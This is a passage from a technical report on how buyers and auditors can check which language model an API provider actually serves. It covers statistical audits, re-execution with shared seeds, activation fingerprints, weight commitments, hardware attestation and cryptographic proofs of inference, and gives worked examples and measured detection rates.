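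The auditor can reduce false alarms by flagging only providers that fail at least three of 12 audits. The honest provider's risk of being flagged then falls from 58 percent to 4.5 percent, while the chance of catching the dishonest one falls from 98 to 72 percent. The auditor can also run larger audits. With 400 requests, the power against this substitute rises from 0.29 to 0.51, about the same as the chance of failing at least one of two smaller audits. The auditor can set the threshold for the whole batch to keep the false-alarm rate near 5 percent. Neither remedy helps if the test has zero power against the substitute.

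False alarms are also a problem when an auditor tests many providers once. Suppose five of 100 Gemma hosts use the cheaper Gemma model for 10 percent of their long answers. The audit should catch all five. If every honest host had a false-alarm rate of 6.9 percent, the audit would also flag six or seven of the other 95. At 0.9 percent, the average rate for the nine honest Gemma hosts, it would flag about one. A single flag is therefore a good reason to test again, and repeated flags are much stronger evidence of substitution.

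### Closed models from resellers

API-TAIL cannot check Claude or GPT, because outsiders do not have the weights. Log-probabilities from the API would not make up for the missing weights, even where a developer returns them. When the researchers used only the 20 most likely tokens at each point, which is all that many APIs return, the test's power to detect the previous Qwen release fell from 0.69 to 0.08 for long answers. The unusual tokens that reveal a substitute mostly rank below the top 20.

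If the seller is a reseller, the auditor can use the developer's own API as the reference. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) does this with one-word answers. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, a language model tends to repeat certain numbers, which differ from model to model. Bruckner gave 165 models ten such tasks in four languages, including naming a colour and flipping a coin. For a typical task and language, a model gave its most common answer 71 percent of the time.

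An auditor can compare the spread of answers from a reseller with that from the official API and accept the reseller if the two are close enough. With the cut-off set so that false alarms and misses were equally common, both rates were 7.3 percent using all 40 combinations of task and language, and 10.6 percent using eight, or about 120 requests. These figures are for complete substitution, and partial substitution would be harder to detect. Bruckner had to leave out models whose hidden reasoning cannot be turned off, such as OpenAI's o-series, because the method depends on the model's immediate answer.

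*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* extends the idea to partial substitution. Its auditor asks for random numbers or strings and counts "tells", which are answers that would be rare from the advertised model. If the advertised model produces tells at rate a and a known substitute at rate b, and the auditor observes rate f, the estimated share of substituted requests is

(f − a) / (b − a).

With a = 2 percent, b = 72 percent and f = 23 percent, for example, the estimate is 30 percent.

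In simulations with 17 models on OpenRouter, the method used 80 requests to detect a substitution rate of 30 percent, with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017. These results exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs because their answers were too hard to tell apart. Many of those pairs were closely related models, which a provider could plausibly substitute for each other. The method tolerates changes in temperature but not all honest differences. It flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts serving the same open-weight model, which the researchers attribute to quantization and serving software.

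Zhang and colleagues tested the fingerprinting program they used on shadow APIs in a trial with endpoints of known identity. It missed 5 percent of substitutions, while the two-sample test missed 19 percent. These error rates are low enough to justify questioning a reseller whose answers match another model's.

### Closed models from their developers

None of these comparisons works when the developer is the seller under suspicion, because its own API supplies the reference answers.

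*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial solution that requires the developer's cooperation. Its system, SUMMARK, watermarks the summary that some developers show in place of the raw reasoning and leaves the answer unchanged.

Before the service starts, a trusted auditor gets access to each model and assigns it a secret list of about 30 percent of the vocabulary, with limited overlap between lists. The auditor then trains a small add-on for each model that makes its summaries use words from its list more often. Later, the auditor needs only a summary and the claimed model name to check whether enough of the words come from that model's list.

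Suppose a 200-word summary contains an average of 60 listed words without the add-on and 90 with it, and the standard deviation is seven. A summary with 60 is then more than four standard deviations below the average for the claimed model, so one summary can be enough to raise suspicion.

The researchers tested SUMMARK on four open-weight models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Half the summaries in each test came from a substitute, and the threshold allowed 1 percent false alarms. On average, the system caught all substituted summaries for programming questions, 99.9 percent for mathematics questions and 97.5 percent for general questions. For the hardest pair of models on general questions, it caught 87 percent. The watermark hardly affected answer quality.

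These results come from small models, and the watermark can be weakened or imitated. Translating the summaries into another language and back lowered the average detection rate on mathematics from 99.9 to 79 percent. In the worst case, a substitute model trained to imitate watermarked summaries passed the check 63 percent of the time.

The watermark also identifies only the source of the summary. If a developer generates summaries and answers separately, the advertised model could write the summary while a cheaper one writes the answer. To rule this out, the auditor would need a technical link between the summary and the answer, or evidence from the developer's servers.

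## What can an auditor who holds the weights check?

A text-only test compares a provider's answers with what the advertised model tends to write. An auditor who has the weights can also run the same input through a trusted copy of the model and compare the results, a method computer scientists call re-execution. If computers always gave the same result for the same input, one mismatched answer would expose a substitution.

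An auditor can repeat the computation in less time than the original run took. A model generates text one token at a time, but the auditor already has the finished answer and can process all of it in a single pass, which gives the model's scores at every position. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) estimate in *DiFR* that such a pass handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation.

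### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added, and that order changes with how busy the server is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a sum of four numbers. Suppose a chip with two processors keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If the chip has only this sum to do, it splits the sum between the processors. One adds 1,000 and 4 and rounds to 1,000, and the other adds 4 and 4 to get 8. The total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. If the chip has four such sums to do, it gives each processor whole sums. The processor adds from left to right and rounds back to 1,000 after each addition, so the result is 1,000.

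The number of requests a server processes together, or batch size, changes with demand. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article, identifies this as the main reason the same request gets different answers at a temperature of zero. The company asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 responses gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts differed more after that. The most common answer appeared 78 times, so an auditor who reran the prompt once would have had less than an 8 percent chance of matching an honest host's answer.

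Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. But these kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the workload. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

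The reported slowdown differs greatly among later systems. The developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, measured an average of 34 percent and recommended their deterministic mode mainly for debugging (LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025)). *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with 11 requests in progress whose output fell by 56 percent when just one request needed a reproducible answer, because all 11 had to use the slower kernels. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fill every batch up to a fixed size with dummy entries. One step of generation took 19 milliseconds with ordinary serving, 33 with their method and 88 with the slower kernels. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a delay of 1.8 percent with custom kernels for one generation of Nvidia chips.

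Deterministic modes do not always produce identical scores. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, by checking whether the model's scores matched to the last bit. The comparison that matters for auditing is between the host's token-by-token generation and the auditor's single pass over the finished text. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched at all 384 positions, and the fourth matched at only three positions. With Gemma3-4B, none of the four matched at more than 192. Many of these differences would be too small to change a token, but they rule out an audit that requires identical scores.

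Qin and colleagues built an engine that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, and they give a partly machine-checked proof that it always will. The guarantee covers one chip and one fixed configuration, so an auditor with a different type of chip could still get different scores. If caching is on, the auditor may also have to restore what the server had cached, as the experimenters did in *Same Request, Different Answer* to make answers repeat exactly.

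### Sharing the random seed

Since exact agreement is hard to get, Karvonen and colleagues measure how far the provider's tokens depart from the auditor's and ask whether rounding could explain the difference. Their method, Token-DiFR, also accounts for the deliberate randomness in sampling. A program's random numbers come from a seed, a starting number that determines the rest. If the provider and the auditor use the same seed and sampling procedure, they should draw the same tokens.

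Many servers sample by adding a random number g(i), scaled by the temperature T, to the score s(i) of each token, and then choosing the token with the highest total. The auditor computes the same totals and records the gap between the highest one and that of the token c that the provider returned:

gap = max [s(i) + T × g(i)] − [s(c) + T × g(c)]

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the scores of "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome" are 5.0, 4.6 and 3.0. The seed gives the random numbers 0.2, 0.9 and −0.5, so the totals are 5.2, 5.5 and 2.5, and the model should write "Lyon". The gap between the highest total and the returned word's total is zero if the provider returns "Lyon" and 3 if it returns "Rome". Rounding can reverse the order of two nearly equal totals but would almost never produce a gap of 3.

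In honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B on different chips, more than 99.8 percent of tokens had a gap of 0.15 or less. With weights quantized to four bits, about 2 percent of tokens had a gap above 1. Most tokens are the same either way, so the auditor has to average the gaps over many of them.

The shared seed also prevents a host from hiding quantization by lowering the temperature, a trick that works against some text-only tests. A four-bit model's text has, on average, slightly higher surprisal (lower probability) under the original model, but a lower temperature can hide the difference. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature, a test based on average surprisal did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model.

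The table gives each result as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from a dishonest set-up looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest batch. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. A test with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that an auditor needs, so the table also gives a stricter version, which counts only thresholds that flag at most 1 percent of honest batches. The results are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. "Eight-bit cache" means that the server stored its intermediate results for earlier tokens at reduced precision.

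| Method | What the provider changed | Tokens checked | AUC | Stricter AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Four-bit weights | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| Token-DiFR | Four-bit weights | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Token-DiFR | Eight-bit cache | 300 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| Token-DiFR | Eight-bit cache | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Token-DiFR | Temperature of 1.1, not 1.0 | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |
| Activation-DiFR | Four-bit weights | 2 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
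| Activation-DiFR | Eight-bit cache | 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

An auditor who holds the weights can easily detect quantization, which text-only tests mostly miss, from a thousand tokens, or a few long answers. A small temperature change went undetected because unaltered runs on different chips varied by about as much. When the auditor used the same type of chip and the same software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Partial substitution is harder to detect because answers from the advertised model dilute the average. An auditor can score each answer separately, but each must then be long enough to give a clear result.

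Token-DiFR requires the provider only to accept a seed from the buyer and disclose how it samples. If a host does not do this, an auditor can set the temperature to zero, so that sampling uses no random numbers. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five public hosts of Llama-3.1-8B this way, with 2,000 prompts each. Groq's answers were about as close to the original as its advertised precision implied, and Silicon Flow's matched the eight-bit weights it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further off, but the last two hosts used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest host could also pass this check by running the true model only when a request sets the temperature to zero.

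### Fingerprints of the computation

The methods in the last two rows of the table use more than the text. As a model processes a token, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. In Activation-DiFR, the provider compresses some of these into a short fingerprint and sends it with the answer. The auditor computes the same fingerprint and measures the distance between the two. Two models' activations differ slightly even when the models produce the same token, so an auditor can learn as much from the activations for two tokens as from the text of hundreds.

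TOPLOC, an earlier method, works similarly. According to *VeriLLM* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest activations of the final layer after every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes, or about 8 kilobytes for an answer of 1,000 tokens. TOPLOC stores the activations as a polynomial, in effect a curve through 128 points, and the auditor checks whether the recomputed values lie close to it. An ordinary hash, a short code computed from data, would not work because a single rounding difference changes it completely. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models is too coarse to catch quantization. Their own fingerprints needed 25 to 75 percent less data for the same accuracy.

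Neither kind of fingerprint shows which model wrote the text. A host can write the answer with a small model, run the advertised model over the finished text once, and send a genuine fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the host would save nothing, since it must still run the advertised model. Their own speed estimate suggests that the host would save money. If one pass over finished text costs a quarter as much as generating it, and the small model costs a tenth as much as the advertised one, the host pays 35 percent of what it would cost to generate the answer with the advertised model. To detect this substitution, the auditor also needs to check the tokens against a shared seed.

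Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, measured how well a model's raw scores distinguish rounding differences from cheating. They summed the differences in score over the whole vocabulary for sequences of three tokens. Changing the batch size produced a total difference of at most 11, while one step of further training produced at least 471 and eight-bit quantization at least 3,499. They did not vary the type of chip, so the differences between companies that serve the same model honestly are likely to be larger than 11.

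Pal and colleagues use this to let a buyer check a host without holding the weights. The buyer hides three test tokens in the prompt and encrypts it so that the host can compute on it without reading it. The host cannot tell which tokens are the test, so it risks getting caught if it skips any. The buyer then compares the scores for the three tokens with a table computed in advance by someone who has to be honest. The main weakness is that a host can skip a very small number of tokens with little risk. If the prompt has 97 tokens, a host that skips one of the total of 100 passes 97 percent of the time, although it saves very little computation. The encryption also adds a lot of computation. A variant that adds noise is about 15 times faster than the leading cryptographic proof system, but such proofs take thousands of times as long as ordinary inference.

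### Committing first and opening a few values

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose another check for buyers who cannot run the model. The provider fixes its whole computation in advance, and the buyer inspects a random sliver of it. It goes like this:

1. When training ends, someone publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes every one of them. The provider can later reveal any single weight and prove that it belongs to the set.
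2. For each request, the provider sends the answer with a second commitment, to all the activations it computed.
3. Only then does the buyer pick a random value in the model's output. The provider reveals that value, the activations that fed into it and the weights that connect them.
4. The buyer redoes this one piece of arithmetic, picks one of the inputs at random and repeats the check a layer further back, until it reaches the original request.

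Each check uses the basic formula of a neural network, in which an activation is a function φ of a weighted sum of the activations before it:

a(j) = φ(Σ w(i,j) × a(i))

If the inputs are 4, 1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.5, −1 and 2, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the result should be 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. If the provider ran another model, its activations do not fit the committed weights, and it cannot change them after learning which ones the buyer will inspect.

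On Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof of the same computation took 388 seconds. The faster method sends more data, about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for the full proof.

Checking random paths also guarantees less, because the formal argument covers only a provider that runs a substantially different model and commits to that model's real activations. In the experiments, every path through the network distinguished the chat version of Llama-2-7B from the base version, and attempts to forge activations that would fit a false answer failed on all of roughly 3.5 million paths. But a quantized copy may behave too similarly to count as substantially different. A cleverer forger could also concentrate the inconsistency in a single activation. If the layer has 4,096 activations, a random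 path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting that one, and the buyer would need about 12,000 paths for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

The scheme works only if whoever published the commitment used the right weights. Each check also reveals part of the model, at roughly 3 megabytes of weights per path, so several thousand checks could reveal much of a 14-gigabyte model. The scheme therefore suits open weights better than closed ones.

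### Referees and deposits

Some networks spread requests over many unvetted hosts. A buyer can send the same request to two hosts and accept the answer if they agree. If they disagree, a referee has to find out which is right without redoing all the work.

In refereed delegation, both hosts commit to every step of their computation. The referee compares their results at the halfway point. If the results match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The referee repeats this comparison on the half that contains the disagreement, so finding the first disputed step among a billion takes about 30 rounds. The referee then performs that step to see which host got it wrong. Anchuri and colleagues give a version for neural networks.

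Refereed delegation works if at least one of the two hosts is honest. If both run the same cheap model, their outputs agree and there is no dispute to referee. Two honest hosts with different chips would disagree at the first rounding difference, and the referee would blame one of them. The method therefore needs exact reproducibility, which deterministic serving has so far achieved only on matching equipment.

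VeriLLM, by Wang and colleagues, uses random rechecks that tolerate rounding differences. Hosts commit to their activations on a public blockchain, an unpredictable lottery selects some of those activations, and other members of the network recompute them. The same machines serve customers and perform checks, and they can't tell which kind of task they have been given, so they can't limit honest work to the checks. One honest verifier is enough, because it can prove a mismatch even if all the others collude with the host.

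Wang and colleagues estimate that verification takes 1 percent as much computing time as inference. Their formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of prompt and answer, which gives 1 percent only if the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt. It also omits the time needed to process the answer. At the speeds that Karvonen and colleagues estimate, a full replay would take between a fifth and a third as much computing time as generating the text. Checking only a few requests would still keep the average across all requests low.

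Rechecks deter cheating only if the host loses something by failing. In some networks, hosts put down a deposit and lose it when a result proves false. Suppose a host saves 0.2 cents on each substituted request, and verifiers recheck one request in 1,000 and always recognise a substitute. The host then saves $2 on average before it fails a check, so a deposit of a little over $2 removes the gain. If the verdict arrives 100,000 requests late, the host can save another $200, so the deposit has to cover that too.

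False alarms matter more here than in an ordinary audit, because a host that fails a check automatically loses money. If one recheck in 1,000 wrongly fails, an honest host that serves a million requests and has 1,000 of them rechecked will lose its deposit about once. VeriLLM therefore lets a disputed check go to a full cryptographic proof before anyone decides the case.

### Closed weights

Anyone with suitable hardware can replay an open-weight model's answers. For a closed model, only the developer or an auditor it gives access to can do so. A buyer who suspects a reseller of substituting another model for a closed one would therefore still need the developer's help.

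Developers also have reasons to run these checks. One of the faults that degraded Claude in 2025 kept it from choosing the most likely tokens, and Anthropic took weeks to find it. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a milder fault, in which the server picked one token in 100 at random from the model's top two, ignoring their probabilities. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the gaps did not reveal this fault, but a score that gave more weight to rare large gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

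An outside auditor of a closed model would need much more than the weights. To replay an answer, the auditor must know the numerical precision, the hidden prompt, the sampling procedure and the seed. If a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, the server must also record which tokens the large model accepted. The auditor also needs honest reference runs on the developer's types of chip to learn how much variation is normal. The answers being checked must come from a random sample of real customers' traffic, so that the developer cannot single out test requests.

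Such an audit would expose the model, the developer's instructions to it, details of the serving system and customers' private text. Few developers would let the weights leave their own servers, because a leak could cost them the whole value of the model.

Even an auditor with full access may have been given the wrong weights. The auditor can compare an open-weight model with the public original, but a developer could serve a cheaper closed model under the name of the expensive one. If it then gave the auditor the cheaper model's weights, every replay would match. A commitment to the weights, published at release, would expose a later switch. If independent evaluators had tested the model under the same commitment, the auditor would also know that the weights in use are the ones that produced the published scores.

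The auditor could instead work on the developer's premises and run the trusted copy on the developer's machines. The weights would stay where they are, but the auditor would need evidence that those machines ran the software and weights the developer named.

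## Can hardware attest which model ran?

Some processors can produce evidence of which program they loaded. They can set up a trusted execution environment, a protected region that the machine's other software, including its operating system, can neither read nor change. The processor computes a hash, called a measurement, of the program it loads there and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who checks the signature and recognises the measurement knows that a genuine chip loaded that program.

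This procedure, remote attestation, lets a buyer check the machine instead of the answers. It works as well against a provider that would substitute another model on one request in 1,000 as against one that would do so on every request. Rounding differences cannot cause a false alarm, because the check does not involve rerunning the model.

Language models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. NVIDIA supports it on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPU generations, according to the company's *Confidential AI Solutions*. NVIDIA burns a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU at the factory and never exposes the key to software.

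### Weights load after the measurement

The processor takes its measurement when the server starts, but the server reads the model's weights from disk later, so a basic report doesn't cover the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design sketch by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a protected program that is a general-purpose loader and can run many models. A report on that program alone would identify the loader but not the model.

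Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves open-weight models from protected machines, closes this gap by putting a hash of the weights into the start-up settings that the processor measures. It splits the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes groups of those hashes until a single 32-byte value remains. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks, and changing one bit in any of them changes the final value. Whenever the server reads a block, the operating system checks it against this value and returns an error if it doesn't match.

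The checks make loading about 80 percent slower on a fast disk, but they stop once the weights are in the GPU's memory, so they don't slow down answers. Preparing the 554-gigabyte model Kimi K2 took Tinfoil about 13 minutes, and a host does this only once per model.

The server program can also hash the weights itself and add the result to the signed report. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that does this once at start-up and then signs, for each answer, a record that links the weights, the hidden prompt, the input and the output.

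### One attested call

A call to a Tinfoil model involves these steps, according to Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture*:

1. Before anyone calls, Tinfoil publishes a configuration file with the hashes of the weights and the server software. An automated build works out the measurement that a chip with this configuration should report, and enters it in a public log that accepts additions but no changes.
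2. When the server starts, its main processor hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system and the start-up settings, which include a hash of the configuration file. The server also checks that each GPU is genuine and in its protected mode, and shuts down if one is not.
3. The server loads the weights, and the operating system rejects any block that does not match the published hash.
4. The server generates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the public key.
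5. The buyer's software checks the signature against the chip maker's root certificate and compares the measurement with the one in the public log.
6. If both are right, the buyer's software opens an encrypted connection, confirms that the server is using the key in the report, and only then sends the prompt.

Without the last check, a provider could produce reports on one machine running the promised model and answer customers from another, or it could replay an old report. The developer Cohere, which offers a similar service, prevents replays on AMD processors by having the customer's software send a random number that the new report must contain (Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*).

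Tinfoil's buyers connect first to a router, which runs in its own protected region and checks the model's server before forwarding anything to it. The router's measured program includes the list that matches model names to published configurations, so Tinfoil cannot point a name at another model without releasing a router with a different measurement.

A reseller could use the same arrangement. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running resellers' routing software in protected regions, which would let buyers find out whether that software can rewrite the model name in a request. But if the reseller buys from a developer that offers no attestation, the reseller's attestation can't show which model ran behind the developer's API.

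### What the protection costs

After finding text-only tests unreliable, Cai and colleagues turned to hardware protection and measured how much it slows a server. They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without the protection on one NVIDIA H100, a Hopper chip, using the serving program vLLM.

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Unprotected | Protected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
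| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

The last row matters most to providers because they charge by the token and serve many customers at once. A busy host would need about 3 percent more chip time for the same output. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the GPU, according to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of unprotected speed on Blackwell chips, a best case that is close to the busy-server result.

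Cai and colleagues tested a small model on a single GPU, whereas the largest models need several. NVIDIA's newer systems can protect up to eight linked Blackwell chips. Their test measured only speed, and no one tried to serve the wrong model from a protected machine. Cai and colleagues' argument that attestation would prevent this is therefore based on how the hardware is supposed to work.

### Private systems may not identify the model

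Companies mostly offer protected inference to keep customers' prompts secret. To trust that secrecy, a customer needs evidence that the software will not leak the prompt, but not necessarily of which model processes it.

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on users' phones. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes its protected processors, encrypted connections and public ledger of hashes of the server programs. It mentions no hash of the weights that a user could check. Google's own systems compare the machines' reports with internal reference values, and the company planned to let outside experts inspect that evidence in later releases. A Pixel owner can see in the phone's network log that a request went to Private AI Compute, but the log entry does not identify the version of Gemini that answered.

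When Apple extended its Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres in June 2026, its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* similarly presented the move as an extension of its privacy commitments. The sketch by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is meant to keep both the customer's data and the developer's weights secret. In it, letting the customer verify the software is useful but optional.

Cohere comes closer to identifying the model. Its encrypted service, still in beta, runs Cohere's models on protected machines, and any change of model changes the measurements. The customer's software won't connect if the measurements differ from the approved values, and each response comes with a certificate the customer can keep. Cohere publishes the approved values, and a public log shows when it approves something new. Customers can tell that the service matches what Cohere approved, but they need other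 evidence that the approved model is the one Cohere advertised.

### What the buyer still has to trust

Cai and colleagues write that attestation shifts trust from the provider's honesty to the integrity of the hardware manufacturer. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could sign a false report for any machine. The buyer also relies on firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the chip. Some of it is closed-source, so outsiders cannot inspect what it does, though a report can confirm its version (Cohere's *Security Model*). *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that only one component of NVIDIA's system was open source, and had to infer how some of the others worked.

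Attestation is weaker when the seller makes the chips. Google designs and builds the processors that run Gemini in Private AI Compute, and it hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found that the system gives strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still get around it, for example by authorising a modified server. Their review was about private data, but a company with that power could also authorise a server that runs a cheaper model.

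Attestation identifies the server program but doesn't show that the program handles requests as promised. A program could read the correct 16-bit weights and convert them to four bits in memory, add a hidden prompt, drop half the conversation or send some requests to another machine. A buyer can rule this out only if someone has read the code and settings and knows that the running program was built from them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which everyone who compiles the code gets an identical program, so anyone can compare their own result with the published one.

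Few buyers will read the server code themselves, and a public log does not guarantee that anyone has, as the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out. But the log keeps a permanent record, so a provider that cheated by deploying malicious server code could not hide it afterwards.

Finally, someone has to confirm that the hash belongs to the advertised model. For an open-weight model, a buyer can download the original and compute its hash. Developers can also sign their weights when they publish them, with tools such as the one described in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). The buyer should check which version the hash refers to, because a host could truthfully attest to a quantized copy published under a similar name.

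For a closed model, the public has no original to compare with the model being served. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as a label for one hash and checking that the hash never changes. Like any published commitment, this would expose only a switch made after the hash was published.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) offers a way to link the hash to the model's measured performance without publishing the weights. An auditing program, itself running in a protected region, tests the model on a benchmark and certifies the scores together with the hash of the weights. Buyers can then compare that hash with the one in the server's report. A developer that switched to a cheaper model would have to submit it for testing or serve it without certified scores.

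### When the provider owns the machines

Vendors generally don't promise that their systems will withstand sophisticated physical attacks on the chips. This matters more for model substitution than for privacy. The likely attacker on privacy is a hacker or an employee who cannot easily tamper with hardware in a guarded building, but the suspect in substitution is the provider. A provider that owns the machines can open them, attach equipment and take as long as it likes.

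This risk is smaller if the provider rents machines from a cloud company, because the provider has the motive to cheat but doesn't hold the hardware. Google Cloud rents out protected machines with NVIDIA GPUs, and customers of some of its confidential-computing services can have Intel check the attestation instead of Google (Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*). The buyer would still need evidence that the chip is in the cloud company's building, since a genuine chip can be anywhere.

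A reference design from NVIDIA puts a closed model on the customer's own machines. The developer delivers the weights encrypted, and both sides check the protected environment before the model runs. The provider then has no physical access to the machines, so the risk shifts to the developer, whose weights a customer could steal by breaking the protection.

Defenders of the technology reply that it does not have to be unbreakable. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose definition Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, aims to make breaking in "not an economically or logically viable attack", even for the machine's owner. Suppose a successful physical attack costs a provider $100,000 in equipment and specialists' time. If the provider saves 0.01 cents per request by quantizing, it would need a billion requests to recover the money. The attack would also involve people who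 might reveal it, and the provider could hardly explain it as a routing fault.

This reply is convincing for small hosts and small savings, but less so for a large developer that saves 2 cents per request by serving a much cheaper model, because five million requests would cover the same $100,000. The cost also may not grow with the number of servers, because a provider that extracted the signing key from one chip could use it to vouch for ordinary machines until the manufacturer revoked it.

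A dishonest provider can much more easily offer no attestation at all. Cai and colleagues see adoption as the main barrier, and few services let a customer check a hash of the weights. Demand for privacy may bring the necessary hardware into wider use anyway. A LessWrong post, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, puts the chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch private AI clouds by mid-2027 at about 70 percent. Developers also have a reason to build them because the same protection makes their weights harder to steal. Once a developer has protected machines and an attested server program, adding a hash of the weights to the attestation report should take little extra work.

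## Can a provider prove mathematically which model answered?

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a buyer verify an answer without trusting the chip's manufacturer or hoping that nobody has tampered with the machine, as attestation requires. The provider sends a file along with the answer, and anyone can use it to check on an ordinary computer that the answer follows from one particular set of weights and prompt. A provider has almost no chance of producing a valid file for an answer that those weights would not give, whatever hardware it owns.

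For years, such proofs were practical only for small models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography firm StarkWare. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a system that proves more about each reply but does not keep the weights secret. Both can handle large models, although proving an answer still takes dozens of times as much computation as running the model on the same text.

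### From commitment to proof

The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. The buyer sends a prompt, and the provider runs the model and returns the answer.
3. The provider goes over the finished text again, records every intermediate value and turns the record into a proof.
4. The buyer's software checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

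The scheme by Anchuri and colleagues also starts with a commitment, but its buyer inspects only a few random paths through the network, while a full proof covers every multiplication. A full proof that also reveals nothing about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof. The provider hides the weights by mixing random numbers into the values it reveals, in a way that preserves the equations the buyer checks.

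### Why checking costs less than computing

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50],

where a semicolon starts a new row. The buyer can test this without redoing the multiplication. They pick two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and multiply the second matrix by them, which gives 5 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 28 and 7 × 2 + 8 × 3 = 38. Multiplying the first matrix by 28 and 38 gives 104 and 236. If the claim is right, multiplying the claimed product by 2 and 3 must give the same two numbers, and it does. If the provider had put 51 in the bottom right corner, the last number would have been 239.

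With matrices this small, the check saves the buyer no work. But multiplying two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices takes 125 billion multiplications, and the check takes only 75 million.

A real buyer does not have the weights, so provers use a related method called sumcheck. Every entry in a matrix product is a sum, such as 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 in the example. The provider draws one line through the numbers 1 and 2, which is 1 + t, and another through 5 and 7, which is 5 + 2t. It sends the buyer the product of the two:

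g(t) = (1 + t)(5 + 2t) = 5 + 7t + 2t²

The buyer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 14 = 19, then chooses a random t, say 3, and calculates g(3) = 44. The provider must show that the two lines equal 4 and 11 at t = 3, since 4 × 11 = 44, and must derive both values from the numbers it committed to earlier.

A provider that falsely claimed a sum of 20 would have to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than two values of t, so if the buyer picks t at random from two billion possible values, the buyer has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of missing the lie.

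Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in their survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms. A sum of 5,120 terms, the width of the model Qwen2.5-32B, therefore takes 13 rounds. The provider can reduce a whole matrix product to one such sum by using random multipliers like the ones in the first example.

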